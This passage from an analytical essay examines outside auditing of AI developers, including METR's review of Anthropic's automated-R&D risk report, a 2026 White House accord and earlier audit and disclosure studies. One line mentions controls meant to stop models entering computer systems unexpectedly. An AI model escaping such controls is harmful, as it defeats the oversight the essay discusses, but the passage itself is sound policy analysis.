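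The inspection did reveal information missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite, putting the most likely figure just below two and calling a higher one plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

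The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

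### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit over conflicts of this kind.

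METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though the company gave it free use of its models for the work. METR also seems willing to criticise Anthropic, since in May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to have those supervisors, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave.

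Soon more companies will have outside auditors. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December 2026 to do the following:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
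| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

These dates implement an accord that the companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the announced terms don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

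An experiment in another industry suggests why auditors' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

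The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than a model's safety. But the result is good evidence that being outsiders doesn't make auditors reliable if they depend on the company they inspect. AI audits could also use a central fund and random assignment, if there were enough qualified auditors.

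### What accountability requires beyond transparency

People often call for transparency because they want accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens separates the two in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company or an official, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. On Bovens' account, transparency can supply the information the forum needs, but it doesn't amount to accountability unless a forum uses that information.

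By this standard, the METR inspection provided partial accountability. Anthropic explained itself, and METR asked questions and published a judgement, but METR can't impose any consequence except bad publicity. The Dutch data protection authority had more power, since it could inspect the tax administration's records and fine it. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's own board reviews the company's compliance.

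Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). One is that revealing wrongdoing achieves little when nobody has the power to respond, and may only make people cynical. Another is that disclosure can put the work of oversight on individuals, who are supposed to read what an organisation publishes and act on it. A benefits claimant doesn't have time to do this and has no other benefits office to go to. Inspection by a regulator avoids much of this problem because the regulator does the work for everyone.

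Ananny and Crawford also think that looking inside an algorithm, even when an inspector does it, is often the wrong way to hold a system to account, since the system includes the people and institutions that use the algorithm. They recommend looking across the whole system. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports their view. An auditor assigned only to the risk model could have found the nationality indicator and reported that everything else was in order, while parents were losing a whole year's benefit under the repayment rule.

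This is a strong reason to give auditors a wide remit, but a wider remit usually makes their findings less exact, and companies can dismiss inexact findings more easily.

### Whether audits and disclosure change conduct

The best-known audit that changed AI products was also narrow and relied only on queries. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women.

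Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
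| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all improved, and all did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the audit made a difference. There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had improved too. Both audits used the same photographs, so companies could have prepared for the test without improving as much in ordinary use.

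The audit had no legal force, but it named companies, gave each a score the public could compare, and exposed a fault that engineers knew how to fix. Customers and journalists served as the forum. The same approach might do little for a fault that is expensive to fix, or for a public body with no competitors. It also can't settle whether anyone should use such programs at all, since a more accurate program may be more effective for surveillance.

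Laws that require disclosure have a weaker record. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. A regulator with the power to demand to see the tools could find out.

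Even well-known successes can be doubtful. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) concluded that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined this with better data and found that the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades came in, so illness fell afterwards even in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

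So disclosure doesn't reliably change what organisations do, and the audits that did change it had features that many audits of AI systems lack. In Gujarat, a regulator could punish factories for what auditors found. In *Gender Shades*, the auditors chose their own test and published the results without asking the companies' permission. METR could not publish the evidence it considered most important without permission.

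### Which complaints outside inspection answers

Outside inspection most directly answers the complaint that errors can't be checked. An auditor with the benefits office's records can compare results across thousands of claimants, which no claimant can do from her own letter. An auditor can often show that a system treats groups differently just by querying it, but usually needs records of what happened afterwards to find out whether its decisions are right.

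Outside inspection partly answers the complaint about secrecy. An outside auditor learns what the owner knows, and the public learns what the auditor concludes. People who don't trust the auditor are no better off, unless the owner can prove its claims by the methods Kroll and colleagues describe.

Inspection also partly answers the complaint about unforeseen behaviour, since auditors may test for things the developer didn't think of, or report doubts the developer left out of its public statements. But they can't report dangers that neither they nor the developer can detect.

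An audit doesn't give a claimant the reasons for her own result. She can learn from it that a system is in use, but only if the auditor publishes that fact and it reaches her.

Outside inspection can do more than the other kinds of transparency to address the complaint that nobody takes responsibility, because an auditor with access to records and staff can find out who knew about a problem and who decided to ignore it. But someone still has to hold those people accountable. The royal commission on Robodebt had more power to demand documents and testimony than any AI auditor has now, yet it had to refer officials to other bodies that could act against them.
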